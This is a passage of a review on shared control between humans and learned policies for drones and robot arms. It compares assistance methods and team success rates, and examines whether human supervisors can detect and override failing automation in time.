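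This rule doesn't need to predict the goal, because disagreement in direction is enough to give the human control. Users did not know which rule was active. In simulation, 7 of 14 liked this one best and 6 preferred takeover. On the real arm, 6 of 13 preferred takeover, 4 preferred fixed mixing and 3 preferred mixing by agreement. The groups are too small to show which rule people prefer, but nobody on the real arm ranked unaided control first.

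### Choosing the nearest acceptable action

The assistant that Reddy and colleagues built for Lunar Lander never averages. It estimates the value of every available action, meaning the total future score to expect after taking it, and discards those too far below the best. It then executes whichever remaining action is closest to the human's. An action remains if

value − worst value ≥ (1 − t) × (best value − worst value)

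where t is the tolerance. Suppose a lander has four actions:

| Action | Value | Acceptable at t = 0.6? |
|---|---|---|
| Steer left, engine on | 10 | Yes |
| Steer right, engine on | 6 | Yes |
| Steer right, engine off | 2 | No |
| Steer left, engine off | 0 | No |

The threshold is 0.4 × 10 = 4. If a player steers right with the engine off, the assistant keeps the direction and turns the engine on, because it measures closeness by counting the parts of the command that match. The lander would always go left with the engine on if t were 0, and would do whatever the player commanded if t were 1.

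The formula measures values from the worst action's value because values can be negative. If all four values were 12 lower, the best would be −2, and a threshold of 0.4 times the best would be −0.8, so even the best action would fall below it. Measuring from the worst value keeps the same two actions. However, the rule doesn't account for how large the differences between values are. If the actions were worth 10, 9.9, 9.8 and 9.7, it would still reject the last two, although they are almost as good as the best.

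This assistant infers the goal from the player's inputs without a list of candidate goals. The network that estimates the values receives the player's command along with the sensor readings and learns from feedback on whether each attempt succeeded.

When the human and the assistant conflict, the human's action is executed if it is above the threshold, and the assistant's is executed otherwise. Reddy and colleagues sometimes execute an action other than the best one because people steer by watching what their commands do. A user whose commands have no visible effect can't correct them, so the commands get worse and give the assistant less information. Players found the assistant especially helpful for avoiding crashes, but somewhat inconsistent. They also found that it stabilised the craft so aggressively that it slowed the descent. The threshold may explain some of the inconsistency, since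 the same key press can be executed at one moment and overridden at the next.

The team also set t to 0 whenever the player pressed nothing, so the assistant flew by itself. They added a key for players who wanted the thrusters off, which counted as a command and returned t to 0.6.

### Correcting the human's command

The nearest-action rule needs a short list of actions to choose from, whereas a drone's stick moves continuously. Schaff and Walter (2020), in *Residual Policy Learning for Shared Autonomy*, add a correction instead:

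executed command = human's command + correction

A neural network called a residual policy adds a correction to the pilot's command. Training makes the correction as small as possible on average while keeping a general score, such as one for avoiding crashes, above a set level. If a pilot descends at 3 metres per second close to the ground, the network might add 2 metres per second upward, so that the drone touches down at 1 metre per second. Without the requirement to keep corrections small, the network could prevent crashes by cancelling every command and hovering.

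The network needs no information about the goal. The pilot decides where to go, can change their mind halfway, and ideally just feels that the drone has become easier to fly. However, the training limits only averages, so it does not guarantee that the correction will be small or the resulting command safe at any given moment. The network can override the pilot when the two conflict if it has learned that a large correction is necessary.

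Reinforcement learning takes far more attempts than a person would sit through, so developers train residual assistants with a simulated human. Sha, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation through Real-to-Sim-to-Real Shared Autonomy*, built their simulated human from less than five minutes of recordings of people controlling a robot arm. It finds commands recorded in situations similar to the current one and replays a short stretch of them with some random variation. This method assumes that people steer the same way with help as without it, which may stop being true as they get used to the assistant. The training also rewarded success at a particular assembly task, so this assistant has more of the goal built in than Schaff and Walter's.

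*To the Noise and Back* (Yoneda, Sun and colleagues, 2023) uses a diffusion model to adjust the human's commands. The model is trained to remove random noise that has been added to an expert's commands. During flight, the system adds noise to the human's command and the model removes it, which moves the command towards the one an expert would have given in the same situation.

Suppose that +1 means full left and −1 full right, and that experts facing an obstacle steer at either +0.7 or −0.7. The pilot commands +1. At one level of noise, the noisy command is 0.8 × the pilot's command + 0.6 × a random number. If the random number is 0.5, this gives 1.1. The nearest expert command is +0.7, so removing the noise will probably produce a command near that, which softens the pilot's turn without averaging left and right.

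A setting between 0 and 1 determines how much noise the assistant adds to the human's command, and therefore how much control the human keeps. At 0 the command goes through unchanged, and near 1 almost none of it remains. In a simulation with two goals, the pilot always wanted the left one, but at settings close to 1 the assisted flights split evenly between left and right. The assistant doesn't need to be told which goal the user has in mind, but its training demonstrations must include flights to that goal.

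In Lunar Lander and a variant of it, 17 people rated this assistant more helpful, consistent, responsive, collaborative and trustworthy than unaided control. On a real robot arm, it scored higher on all of these except responsiveness. Diffusion models are slow because they remove noise in many small steps. *FlashBack* (Sun, Ji and colleagues, 2025) replaces them with a related model that runs the network only once per command, which is fast enough for real-time control.

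*Assistron* (2026) instead starts from a pretrained policy's process for generating actions and steers it towards the user's command when the user's input should directly influence the robot.

### Stepping in only when it helps for every goal

Residual and diffusion assistants can alter commands at every step, even when the pilot is flying well. *Shared Autonomy with IDA* (McMahan, Peng and colleagues, 2024) adds a test that determines whether the assistant acts at all. In Interventional Diffusion Assistance (IDA), a diffusion model proposes an action, which replaces the human's only if its expected value is higher for every goal the human might have.

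Suppose a lander has nine possible landing sites. If the pilot steers left, and this is better than the assistant's action for one site but worse for the other eight, the average is (8 − 1)/9, or 0.78, and the pilot's command stands. If the craft is about to flip over, the assistant's action is better for all nine sites, so the assistant steps in.

The test requires a set of possible goals, but not the specific goal the human has chosen. When nobody can supply that set, McMahan and colleagues substitute positions that the vehicle could reach next. The test also requires a reliable estimate of each action's value, which they get by training an expert network in simulation with the goal visible.

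The human's command is followed unless it is worse for every goal on the list, so a single unlikely goal can block help that the pilot needs. The team suggests removing unlikely goals in future work. Eight people played Lunar Lander without knowing which version they had. With this method, they felt that their inputs mattered about as much as when they flew alone, and more than with a diffusion assistant that was always active.

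McMahan and colleagues also prove that a near-optimal pilot does no worse with the test than flying alone, and that a very poor pilot with the test does no worse than the assistant flying by itself. Most pilots fall between these two cases. The value estimates assume that an expert flies the craft from the next step onward. A steep dive towards one of the sites may be the best action for an expert, and the test would then allow it even if the person at the controls can't pull out of the dive.

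## Does the human-policy team do better than either alone?

When people fly or steer with help from a learned policy, the team usually does better than the person alone. It is much less clear that the team does better than the policy alone, because most experimenters never tested the policy by itself. Of the five groups in the table below, only Reddy and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues tested the person alone, the policy alone and the team in a study with human participants.

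The percentages are success rates unless the table says otherwise, and only comparisons within a row are very informative. Constant help comes from a diffusion assistant that is always active, and selective help comes from IDA.

| Study | Task and participants | Human alone | Policy alone | Team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddy and colleagues | Lunar Lander game, 12 people | Fewer successes and more crashes than the team | Fewer successes and fewer crashes than the team | Roughly 30–80% |
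| Reddy and colleagues | Real drone, 4 people | Fewer successes and more crashes than the team | Fewer successes and fewer crashes than the team | Most successes of the three |
| Schaff and Walter | Lunar Lander game, 16 people | Fewer successes and more crashes than the team | Not tested | 90% |
| Schaff and Walter | Simulated drone, 16 people | Fewer successes and more crashes than the team | Not tested | Success clearly better for 7 people, crashes for 11 |
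| Backman and colleagues | Real drone, 28 people | 51.4% | Not tested | 98.2% |
| McMahan and colleagues | Lunar Lander game, 8 people | 14.0% (crashes 85.8%) | Not tested | Constant help 68.2% (crashes 3.6%), selective help 91.7% (crashes 8.2%) |
| Zhou and colleagues | Simulated robot arm, 14 people | 44.0% | 8.3% | 44.0–75.0% |
| Zhou and colleagues | Real robot arm, 13 people | 34.5% | 8.3% | 64.3–77.4% |
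| Zhou and colleagues | Simulated robot arm, altered tasks, expert | 98.8% | 15.0% | 92.6–97.4% |
| Zhou and colleagues | Simulated robot arm, strong policy, expert | 47.4% (86.8% with triple the time) | 91.3% | 94.9% |

### More landings and more crashes

One of the oldest of these studies has the clearest comparison of human, policy and team. In 2018 Reddy and colleagues had 12 people play Lunar Lander for 30 episodes alone and 30 with the assistant. With the assistant, every player landed on target more often and crashed less often than when playing alone. Every player also landed on target more often than the policy did alone, but crashed more often. Schaff and Walter later reported success rates of 30% to 80% for these players, presumably with help.

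The same thing happened on a real drone. Four people had to land a small quadrotor on a pad within 30 seconds with its camera pointing at one of four objects, such as a red chair or a door. They saw only the camera's picture. The policy had the pad's location but was not told which object the person wanted to look at.

As in the game, the policy flew the drone whenever the person pressed no key. When they pressed one, the tolerance t was 1, so the drone did exactly what they commanded. The drone experiment therefore tested takeovers, although the paper is about shared control. People typically turned the drone towards the object first and then left the policy to fly to the pad. The experiment had four participants, and the researchers call the evidence mainly anecdotal. They also counted landing anywhere off the pad as a "crash", so many of the crashes may have done no damage.

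The trade-off between landings and crashes depends on the pilot. Reddy and colleagues also simulated a pilot that steered towards the landing site but ignored gravity and never fired the main engine. It crashed every time when it flew alone. With the assistant, it landed on target in 6.0% of episodes and crashed in 65.0%. Compared with the policy alone, this team had about 15 extra crashes for each extra landing. The slow pilot's team had about nine extra landings for each extra crash, which many operators of cheap drones would accept.

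Some of the extra crashes probably came from having to infer the landing site from a bad pilot's steering, since attempting to land doesn't seem to explain them all. To build their simulated pilots, the researchers trained a network that could see the landing site, then made it slow or error-prone. Before they impaired it, this network landed on target in 72% of episodes and crashed in 3%, so landing on target is not very dangerous for a policy that knows where to go. The comparison is rough, because the researchers trained the two networks separately and by different methods.

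McMahan and colleagues have a similar hidden benchmark, an expert network that sees the landing site. In simulation, it landed on target every time and never crashed. The eight human players, with the best form of help, succeeded in 91.7% of episodes and crashed in 8.2%.

So in both versions of the game, the best pilot may well be a policy that is given the goal and flies without human steering. Letting the player tap the landing site on a map, then leaving the flying to the policy, might beat every method the two groups tested. Steering could still help because people can often recognise a good result more easily than they can describe it beforehand, and Reddy and colleagues designed their method for such cases. Players may also change their minds on the way down. But for a fixed landing pad, tapping a map seems easy enough, and testing a policy that is given the goal would show how much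 the person's steering adds.

### Fewer crashes without more successes

Schaff and Walter tested an assistant that adds a correction to the pilot's command against a placebo that added nothing. Participants didn't know which one they had. In Lunar Lander, 16 people averaged a 90% success rate with the real assistant, and all of them improved. They also rated it as more consistent than the placebo, even though the placebo always behaved the same way. This suggests that such ratings partly reflect how well the flight went.

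The gains were smaller in a second experiment, in which 16 people flew a simulated drone to a floating target. Eleven crashed significantly less often with the assistant, but only seven succeeded significantly more often. The assistant often steadied the drone by overriding the pilot's commands, and more flights ran out of time.

With simulated pilots, assistance sometimes prevented most crashes without helping the pilot complete the task, so crash rate alone can make an assistant look better than it is. In one pairing on the drone task, assistance cut a slow pilot's crash rate from 23.4% to 0.8%, but the pilot's success rate fell from 67.6% to 6.0%. In Lunar Lander, a network that imitated novices crashed in 99.6% of episodes alone and 1.5% with the assistant trained for it, but its success rate stayed at 0.3%.

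Constant help produced a milder version of the same problem for McMahan and colleagues. Their constantly active assistant used the diffusion method of Yoneda and colleagues, at the noise setting that had worked best in that group's own tests. The eight players flew 90 episodes in each condition. Here is how the episodes ended:

| Outcome | Alone | Constant help | Selective help |
|---|---|---|---|
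| Landed on target | 14.0% | 68.2% | 91.7% |
| Crashed or flew out of bounds | 85.8% | 3.6% | 8.2% |
| Landed in the wrong place | 0.2% | 14.4% | 0.0% |
| Ran out of time | 0.0% | 13.8% | 0.1% |

Selective help cut the total failure rate from about 32% to about 8%, but nearly all the remaining failures were crashes. Its crash rate was more than twice that of constant help. With eight players and standard errors of 5.1 and 2.4 percentage points, the difference in crash rates could be due to chance, but the difference in landings is statistically significant.

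Which assistant is better depends on how serious each kind of failure is. In a game, a soft landing outside the flags and a crash both lose the round. For a drone that carries anything valuable or flies near people, a soft landing in the wrong place is much better than a crash, so a designer might choose the assistant that crashes less even if it misses the target more often.

### Twenty-eight people and a real drone

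Backman and colleagues have the strongest evidence that a learned assistant can help people fly a real aircraft. Each participant made ten landings with help and ten without, and half the participants had help first. Individual success rates ranged from 10% to 80% without help, and were at least 90% with it. With help, the average distance from the platform's centre also fell from 32.5 to 9.1 centimetres, and landings took about a third less time.

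The researchers also tested the policy on the same drone with a script in place of the person. The scripted pilot and the policy landed successfully in 49 of 50 attempts (98%), the same rate the human participants achieved with help. The script's skill settings ranged from hopeless to good, and the only failure came at the lowest setting. As in the team's simulations, the pilot's skill made little difference.

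In simulation, the average landing error was 5.3 centimetres when the policy inferred the target platform from the simulated pilot's steering and 4.2 centimetres when the researchers gave it the target directly. The drone averaged in the pilot's commands in both cases. Steering was therefore a good way to convey the target, though slightly worse than specifying it.

The jump in success mostly reflects more precise landings. The study doesn't report a separate crash rate, and most failures without the assistant were landings that fell short of the platform or overshot it. Participants flew inside an arena where an automatic safety system would take control if they headed out of bounds. It did so for only one participant, who was flying without the assistant. These results don't show how often the assistant would prevent a damaging crash outdoors.

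The assistance may also have made people careless. In later assisted landings, participants flew faster, descended more aggressively and aimed less carefully, and some described themselves as "reckless". Each participant made ten assisted landings, and four of the group's five failures happened during a participant's last four. This alone is weak evidence, because a cluster at least that strong would occur about 9% of the time if failures were equally likely at any point. The average landing error is better evidence, because it rose from 8 to 11 centimetres over the assisted landings, a statistically significant increase, while the same people improved with practice when they flew unaided.

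The landings were still very good, and people may take more risks in a laboratory than with their own drone. But the study took about an hour and a half per person. A trial over weeks could show whether the carelessness grows or whether a few frightening moments make people more careful.

An assistant that works well in one setting can also do badly in another. In simulation, the same researchers tried the assistant from Reddy and colleagues on their own landing task. Its landing error averaged 33 centimetres, against 8 for their own method. The platforms were half a metre wide, so a drone 33 centimetres from the centre has missed. The comparison may exaggerate the difference, because people tend to tune their own method more carefully than a rival's. Even so, it is a reason not to assume that a success rate from Lunar Lander will hold for a real aircraft.

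### A weak policy and a strong one

The 2026 study by Zhou and colleagues concerns robot arms, so it bears on flight only indirectly. However, it gives percentages for the human alone, the policy alone and the team, and it uses a much more modern policy, a large pretrained network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. The policy in Reddy's experiments was not given part of the goal, whereas this one was given an instruction and mostly failed to carry it out.

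Thirteen people used the real arm to stack cups and take a pen out of a cup while watching through a webcam. The policy alone succeeded in 8.3% of trials and people alone in 34.5%. In the three shared modes, the success rate was 64.3% with fixed mixing, 67.2% with mixing by agreement and 77.4% with takeover. Each shared mode did significantly better than either the person or the policy alone, which meets the strict definition of synergy. People were in control less than half the time in all three modes.

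Results varied more in simulation. Unaided control and fixed mixing both scored 44.0%, takeover scored 65.5%, and mixing by agreement scored 75.0%. Only mixing by agreement was significantly better than unaided control.

Both baselines call for some caution. The simulated tasks came from a benchmark that rearranges objects and changes instructions to expose weaknesses in such policies, so the policy alone was likely to score low. The researchers also don't say how many times they ran the policy alone. A rate of 8.3% could mean 2 successes in 24 trials or 7 in 84, and the second would be much stronger evidence.

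Some of the failures by people working alone may have been due to the time limit. Trials on the real arm ended after 50 seconds, and successful unaided trials took 42.4 seconds on average. On another simulated benchmark, an expert's unaided success rate rose from 47.4% to 86.8% when the researchers tripled the time limit. A time limit may be realistic in flight, for example when a battery is running down, but the size of the team's advantage then depends on how short the limit is.

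Still, the study gives the best explanation of why some teams gain much more than others. In one simulated task, the human's contribution grew as the researchers moved an object further from its position in the training data. Near that position, the policy did well by itself. Once the object was 15 centimetres or more away, the policy alone succeeded 22.9% of the time, while an expert working with it stayed above 90%.

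The strength of the policy matters just as much. On the benchmark with the time limits, the researchers paired people with two different policies:

| Policy | Alone | With a person | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller, weaker network | 45% | 93% | 48 points |
| Large pretrained network | 91.3% | 94.9% | 3.6 points |

The comparison between the two policies is imperfect because the weaker one did one task at a time and the stronger one did chains of five. The stronger policy completed all five tasks in 19 of 30 chains alone and in 23 of 30 with a person, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

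### When a good policy gets worse

Part of this is a ceiling: a policy that already succeeds 91% of the time leaves only 9 points to gain. But a person can also spoil runs that would have gone well, and a better policy has more of those to spoil. Suppose the policy alone succeeds in a share p of runs, the person rescues a share r of the runs that would have failed, and spoils a share h of the runs that would have succeeded. Then:

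team's success rate = p × (1 − h) + (1 − p) × r

The team beats the policy only if (1 − p) × r is greater than p × h, so p must be below r / (r + h).

Suppose a person rescues 60% of the runs that would fail and spoils 5% of the runs that would succeed (these numbers are invented). If the policy alone succeeds 8.3% of the time, the team succeeds 63% of the time, close to the lowest of the three results on the real arm. If the policy succeeds 91.3% of the time, the person raises success by less than one percentage point, and if it succeeds 99% of the time, the person lowers success to about 95%. The person helps only when the policy's own success rate is below about 92%.

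To improve a 99% policy, this person would have to spoil fewer than about 1 in 165 good runs. None of the studies in the table measured r and h, which would require knowing how each run would have ended without the person. The studies also can't show whether people can spoil so few good runs, since the strongest policy any of them tested with a person was the one at 91.3%.

The formula counts only successes, and the same calculation for crashes could give a different result. A person might prevent a few crashes but also cause many landings to fail harmlessly, for instance by sending the drone around for another try. For an aircraft, that trade-off could be worthwhile.

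### What skilled operators gain

Most participants were beginners, and the task was often hard in a way that favoured the policy. Backman and colleagues used lighting that hid the drone's depth from the pilot, while two cameras on the drone's underside had a clear view of the platforms. Reddy and colleagues gave the lander sturdier legs because people found the ordinary game too difficult. The eight players who landed 14% of the time unaided could hardly have done worse with help.

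People who are already good at a task gain less from sharing control with a policy. In the arm experiments by Zhou and colleagues, an expert working alone succeeded in 98.8% of trials on the altered simulated tasks, slightly more than with any of the shared modes. On three tasks with a real arm, the expert succeeded in 100% of trials alone, 98.3% with mixing by agreement and 93.3% with fixed mixing, which failed in one in five drawer-closing trials. The expert was faster with the policy in simulation, where successful trials took between 11 and 13 seconds, compared with 46 seconds by hand.

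Constant help can ruin a skilled operator's performance. McMahan and colleagues simulated an expert pilot whose success rate in Lunar Lander dropped from 100% to 93.3% with constant help. In a task where a simulated arm had to touch targets, a simulated expert hit 18.8 per minute alone and none with constant help, possibly because the assistant couldn't infer the exact target from the operator's movements. With selective help, the expert kept its full score on both tasks. This result is encouraging for selective help, but a simulated expert doesn't get annoyed or change its habits when something interferes.

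These results are therefore least informative about trained pilots, since none of the flight studies appears to have recruited any. In the study by Backman and colleagues, 71% of participants had at most five hours of experience with drones, and about three people had more than fifty. Experienced pilots landed more accurately than beginners when unaided. With help, experience made no detectable difference, and even beginners did better than the best pilots had done alone. The assistant clearly made up for a lack of skill under bad viewing conditions. A test pilot with a good view and hundreds of hours on the aircraft would perform much better unaided, perhaps so well that the policy would mostly save effort.

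Shared control doesn't always save effort either. Zhou and colleagues also worked with a man with quadriplegia who had long experience of controlling robot arms. On the real arm, the three shared modes matched his unaided success rate and reduced his completion times by 15.5%, but he found all of them more tiring than unaided control, which he ranked first.

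## Can a supervisor notice a failing policy and act in time?

A supervisor can usually stop a slow failure and often can't stop a fast one. The time available starts when the policy first visibly goes wrong and ends when no takeover could prevent the accident any more. Four things have to fit into it:

noticing + deciding + acting + link delay < time until the hazard can no longer be avoided

The link delay is the time the picture takes to reach the supervisor plus the time the command takes to get back.

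### Half a second to save a drone

Suppose a drone flies at 15 metres per second towards an obstacle 30 metres away and can brake at 5 metres per second squared. It needs 22.5 metres to stop (the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration, or 225/10). That leaves 7.5 metres, which the drone covers in half a second. If the link delay is 0.2 seconds, the supervisor has 0.3 seconds to notice, decide and act.

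Flying more slowly helps a great deal, because it shortens the braking distance and also gives the supervisor more time per metre:

| Speed | Braking distance | Time before braking must start | Left after a 0.2 s link delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 2.5 m | 5.5 s | 5.3 s |
| 10 m/s | 10 m | 2.0 s | 1.8 s |
| 15 m/s | 22.5 m | 0.5 s | 0.3 s |
| 20 m/s | 40 m | Already too late | Already too late |

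The supervisor's time budget also depends on the escape manoeuvre. If the drone at 15 metres per second can miss the obstacle by moving 2 metres sideways, and can accelerate sideways as hard as it brakes, the dodge takes about 0.9 of the 2 seconds before impact. Before subtracting the link delay, that leaves the supervisor 1.1 seconds, more than twice as long as braking does. But choosing a direction may take longer than commanding a stop.

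A late takeover can make a collision less severe. If braking starts after one second, the drone still hits the obstacle, but at 8.7 metres per second, with a third of the kinetic energy it would have had without braking.

A slow docking gives the supervisor more time. Suppose a spacecraft approaches its target at 0.1 metres per second from 10 metres away and can brake at 0.01 metres per second squared. It needs half a metre to stop, so the supervisor has 95 seconds to notice a failure and command braking, and a link delay of a few seconds hardly matters.

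UC Davis' *AI-Enabled Decision Support for EVA Operations* gives communication delays of up to 20 minutes for a Mars mission, roughly the time a radio signal takes to travel one way. Controllers on Earth could therefore see a bad approach 20 minutes late, and their command to stop would arrive 20 minutes after that. They can approve a plan beforehand, but any live override has to come from a crew on the spot or from the spacecraft's own computer.

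### What watching does to attention

The calculations above assume that the supervisor is looking, but people are bad at watching for rare events. Norman Mackworth showed this in the 1940s by having volunteers watch a clock-like pointer for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed noticeably more of the jumps after the first half-hour.

A policy is harder to supervise when it rarely fails. If it fails in one flight out of 1,000 and a supervisor watches 20 flights a day, a failure occurs about once every 50 working days, and on the other 49 the supervisor can look away without missing one.

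When a supervisor stops monitoring automation closely, researchers call the lapse complacency, though it often looks like a sensible division of attention. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in a 2010 review that complacency appears mainly when other tasks compete for a person's attention, that it affects experts and beginners alike, and that simple practice does not overcome it. These findings suggest that hiring better pilots would not solve the problem.

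Supervising more vehicles gives an operator more competing tasks. *Teammates Instead of Tools* describes a simulation of surveillance missions in which one operator controlled four vehicles. Even without hostile activity, the workload was above the acceptable limit for most of the mission. The paper also cites evidence that operators neglect to monitor automated partners when unrelated work peaks, and that they detect fewer targets and lose track of the situation as they watch more systems. A company that wants one supervisor for ten drones therefore can't assume that each drone will get a tenth of the supervisor's attention, since a drone may get none at the moment it fails.

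A supervisor who is watching may still not know enough to act. Situation awareness means knowing what the vehicle and its surroundings are doing and what will probably happen next. In an early experiment, people did a navigation task with the help of an expert system, which then failed. Low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure. Participants had stopped working out the problem themselves and had to start again under time pressure.

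Cars show that automation doesn't have to reduce a supervisor's awareness. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a review, found that awareness deteriorates compared with manual driving when the driver does something else at the same time. Adaptive cruise control only manages speed, so the driver still has to watch the road, whereas a highly automated car lets the driver stop watching. The loss of awareness therefore depends largely on what drivers do with the attention that automation frees, which is a problem for manufacturers because freeing attention is a large part of what they sell.

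### Does more automation make failures worse?

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, defend the idea that automation is like a tree, which falls harder the taller it has grown. On this view, more automation improves performance and reduces workload while it works, but leaves people worse off when it fails.

A meta-analysis of 18 experiments ranked the versions of automation within each experiment from least to most automated and correlated those ranks with performance, on a scale from −1 to +1. More automation correlated with better performance while the automation worked (+0.51, from 16 experiments), but with worse performance when it failed and people had to do the task by hand (−0.34, from nine experiments).

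The correlation after a breakdown was far stronger, at −0.90, in experiments that compared versions ranging from automation that analyses information to automation that selects actions. This result seems the most relevant to a learned policy that flies a drone, because such a policy selects actions. However, it rests on only two of the nine breakdown experiments, so the exact figure is unreliable.

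Most participants in these experiments were students, and critics doubt that the result carries over to professionals. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested licensed operating crews in a full-scope simulator of a nuclear power plant. As automation increased, the crews' situation awareness rose and they handled failures no worse. In an earlier exchange, they had argued that simple and complex systems differ in kind and that results from one therefore can't predict performance in the other.

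The reply from Wickens and colleagues is mostly convincing. The automation in the nuclear study guided crews through test procedures and never failed. The fault was in a plant valve, so it is unsurprising that working automation didn't make crews worse at handling it. The awareness test measured whether operators knew which readings were important, but they could know that a valve mattered without knowing whether it was open. With only eight crews in each condition, the study could also have missed a real difference. The crews' own ratings did suggest that they felt further out of the loop with more automation.

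The nuclear study did not cover failures of the automation itself, which is the situation when a supervisor has to override a learned policy. The meta-analysis is therefore the better guide, although its supporters accept that its relevance to real workplaces is still an open question. The size of the effect for a trained safety pilot is unknown.

One possible remedy is to leave the person part of the job. In *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), a computer found and identified a target, and either the pilot or the computer then controlled the weapon's release. Pilots responded faster to a monitoring task when they controlled the release themselves. Shared control might keep a drone pilot alert in the same way, since the pilot never stops steering. But Backman and colleagues' participants steered throughout and still grew careless as they got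 used to the help.

### How long a takeover takes

Most measurements of takeover time come from driving simulators. Bo Zhang, Joost de Winter and colleagues pooled 129 studies in 2019 and found an average of a little under three seconds, though times varied widely. Drivers were slower when holding a phone or looking at something else, and faster when the situation was urgent.

These times understate how long a supervisor needs when a policy fails without warning. In many of the studies, an alarm told drivers to take over and the time was measured from the alarm, so it excludes the time needed to notice a problem. Drivers may also have their hands on the wheel before they have worked out what to do. The next section covers whether a policy can raise such an alarm itself.

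Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain*, looked at that second part. They asked 315 people to rate how good or bad various outcomes would be, such as braking when the car was right to suggest it and braking when it was wrong to. They then weighted these ratings by how often the car's advice was correct, and counted the decision with the highest value as the best. For example, if the advice is right 80% of the time and a driver rates necessary braking at +8 and needless braking at −2, following the advice to brake is worth 0.8 × 8 − 0.2 × 2, or 6.

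In simulator experiments with 54 people each, drivers came close to the best decision when they had more than about 3.5 seconds. With less time, they fell back on simple, cautious choices, such as always avoiding a collision whatever the car suggested. The experiments measured decisions against the drivers' own preferences, not crashes, so they don't show that the rushed decisions were dangerous. Braking by reflex is fine for a drone heading for a wall, but it could be wrong on a landing approach where continuing is safest.

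If the supervisor in the drone example needs three seconds, they have no chance at 15 metres per second and too little time at 10. At 15 metres per second, the failure would have to be visible 70.5 metres from the obstacle to leave three seconds plus the link delay.

The supervisor may easily see the obstacle from that far away, but it is harder to see that the policy is failing, because a good policy wouldn't need to brake yet either. A drone that can stop in 22.5 metres looks the same at 40 metres whether it is about to brake hard or has failed to detect the obstacle. The supervisor must either wait, and be too late if the policy is failing, or take over from a policy that was probably fine.

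Making the policy fly more cautiously than it has to gives the supervisor time to notice a failure and act. If a drone normally starts to brake about 70 metres away, at a gentle 1.6 metres per second squared, the supervisor can see that something is wrong if it hasn't slowed by then, and still has time to intervene. The planners of Have Leash did something similar when they specified that the network should close in slowly on the lead aircraft. The caution reduces performance. Training a policy to land as fast as possible, as was done for the heaving platform, rewards it for using up the margin that its supervisor needs.

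### What happened on the road

By far the most experience with people supervising automation for hours comes from road vehicles, and one road accident is the standard example of a supervisor reacting too late. In March 2018 an Uber test car under computer control hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board, the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never recognised her as a pedestrian or predicted her path correctly. The operator had been looking down at a phone and looked up about a second before the crash.

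The Board concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, but nearly all of that time passed before the operator noticed the danger. Uber shares the blame. Its design relied on her for hard emergency braking, it had reduced the crew from two operators to one some months earlier, and the Board criticised its poor safeguards against complacency. Her job required long, uneventful monitoring, a kind of task that people have performed poorly in experiments since Mackworth's.

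A single crash can't show how common such lapses are. With partial automation, the car steers and manages its speed while the driver supervises. In *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, Vasta and Biondi (2025) note that some studies found many more glances away from the road when drivers used it, and that others did not. They report the same disagreement about mental workload.

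Insurers have instead looked for an effect on crashes. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety and its sister organisation in the United States studied Nissan and BMW cars, and in 2024 reported little evidence that partial automation prevents crashes. This does not show that partial automation causes them. Its effect is also hard to isolate, because cars that have it usually also have automatic emergency braking, their buyers may drive differently, and insurance records rarely include whether the system was on when the crash happened.

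The most useful evidence on overrides would come from comparing automated cars that have a safety driver with the same cars without one. Companies run both, and US regulators collect crash reports for both, but the reports don't include the distance driven, so they can't be used to calculate crash rates. Waymo, which runs taxis with nobody at the wheel, has published its mileage. Its own researchers estimated that over 56.7 million miles up to January 2025, the taxis had about 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had. This is good evidence about the policy but not about supervision, because neither the taxis nor the human drivers had a supervisor.

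Comparing crash rates with and without safety drivers wouldn't settle the matter either, because companies remove the driver where the software already does well and keep one for new cities, new software and difficult roads. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the software alone crashes once per million kilometres on easy roads and ten times on hard ones, and that a safety driver prevents half the crashes on both. If the company uses safety drivers only on the hard roads, supervised cars crash five times per million kilometres and unsupervised cars once, so safety drivers appear to raise the crash rate when they actually halve it. Only a trial that assigned safety drivers at random, on the same roads with the same software, would avoid this problem, and few companies would want to run one on public streets.

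### Do displays and explanations help?

A display can warn the supervisor earlier, though it can't make them react faster. Suppose the drone's video shows the policy's planned path running through the obstacle when the drone is still 60 metres away. The supervisor now has 2.3 seconds after the link delay instead of 0.3. Some policies plan a path, which makes it easy to display. The landing network from the first section outputs only its next command, so engineers would have to predict its path by running the network forward in a simulator. That prediction could be wrong in the same unfamiliar situations where the supervisor needs it.

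In *Human-Autonomy Teaming Assistant to Support Small Uncrewed Aircraft Systems for Wildland Firefighting*, Dulchinos, Pradhan and colleagues tested a different kind of display at NASA. Ten certified drone pilots each supervised four simulated drones that were mapping a wildfire. In half the trials, an assistant showed a colour-coded risk score from 0 to 100, sent a message when the score changed and recommended actions, such as landing all the drones when visibility dropped. Pilots could type "why" to get the reasons.

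The assistant made no significant difference to performance, workload, situation awareness or trust. Average awareness was 27.25 out of 46 with it and 27.40 without. Pilots still seemed to prefer having it. With ten participants, the study could only have detected a large effect, and workload was so low in both conditions that there was little room to reduce it. The researchers also scripted the changes in risk and described the study as exploratory. The study is therefore weak evidence against such displays, but it is a reason to be cautious about relying on pilots' stated preferences.

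Explanations of why a system did something work better when people have time to read them. In *Are Explanations Helpful Under Uncertainty?*, people diagnosed faults on a spacecraft with the help of an AI system. They did worse when the evidence was ambiguous, which was also when fuller explanations helped most. In *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams*, experts working under time pressure found explanations useful, but mostly in retrospect. They rarely asked for one during the task because they felt they had no time, and when the agent decided fastest, they thought they learned more from watching it than from reading its explanations. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, a review of 20 papers on explanations, cites studies in which explanations increased mental load or slowed people down.

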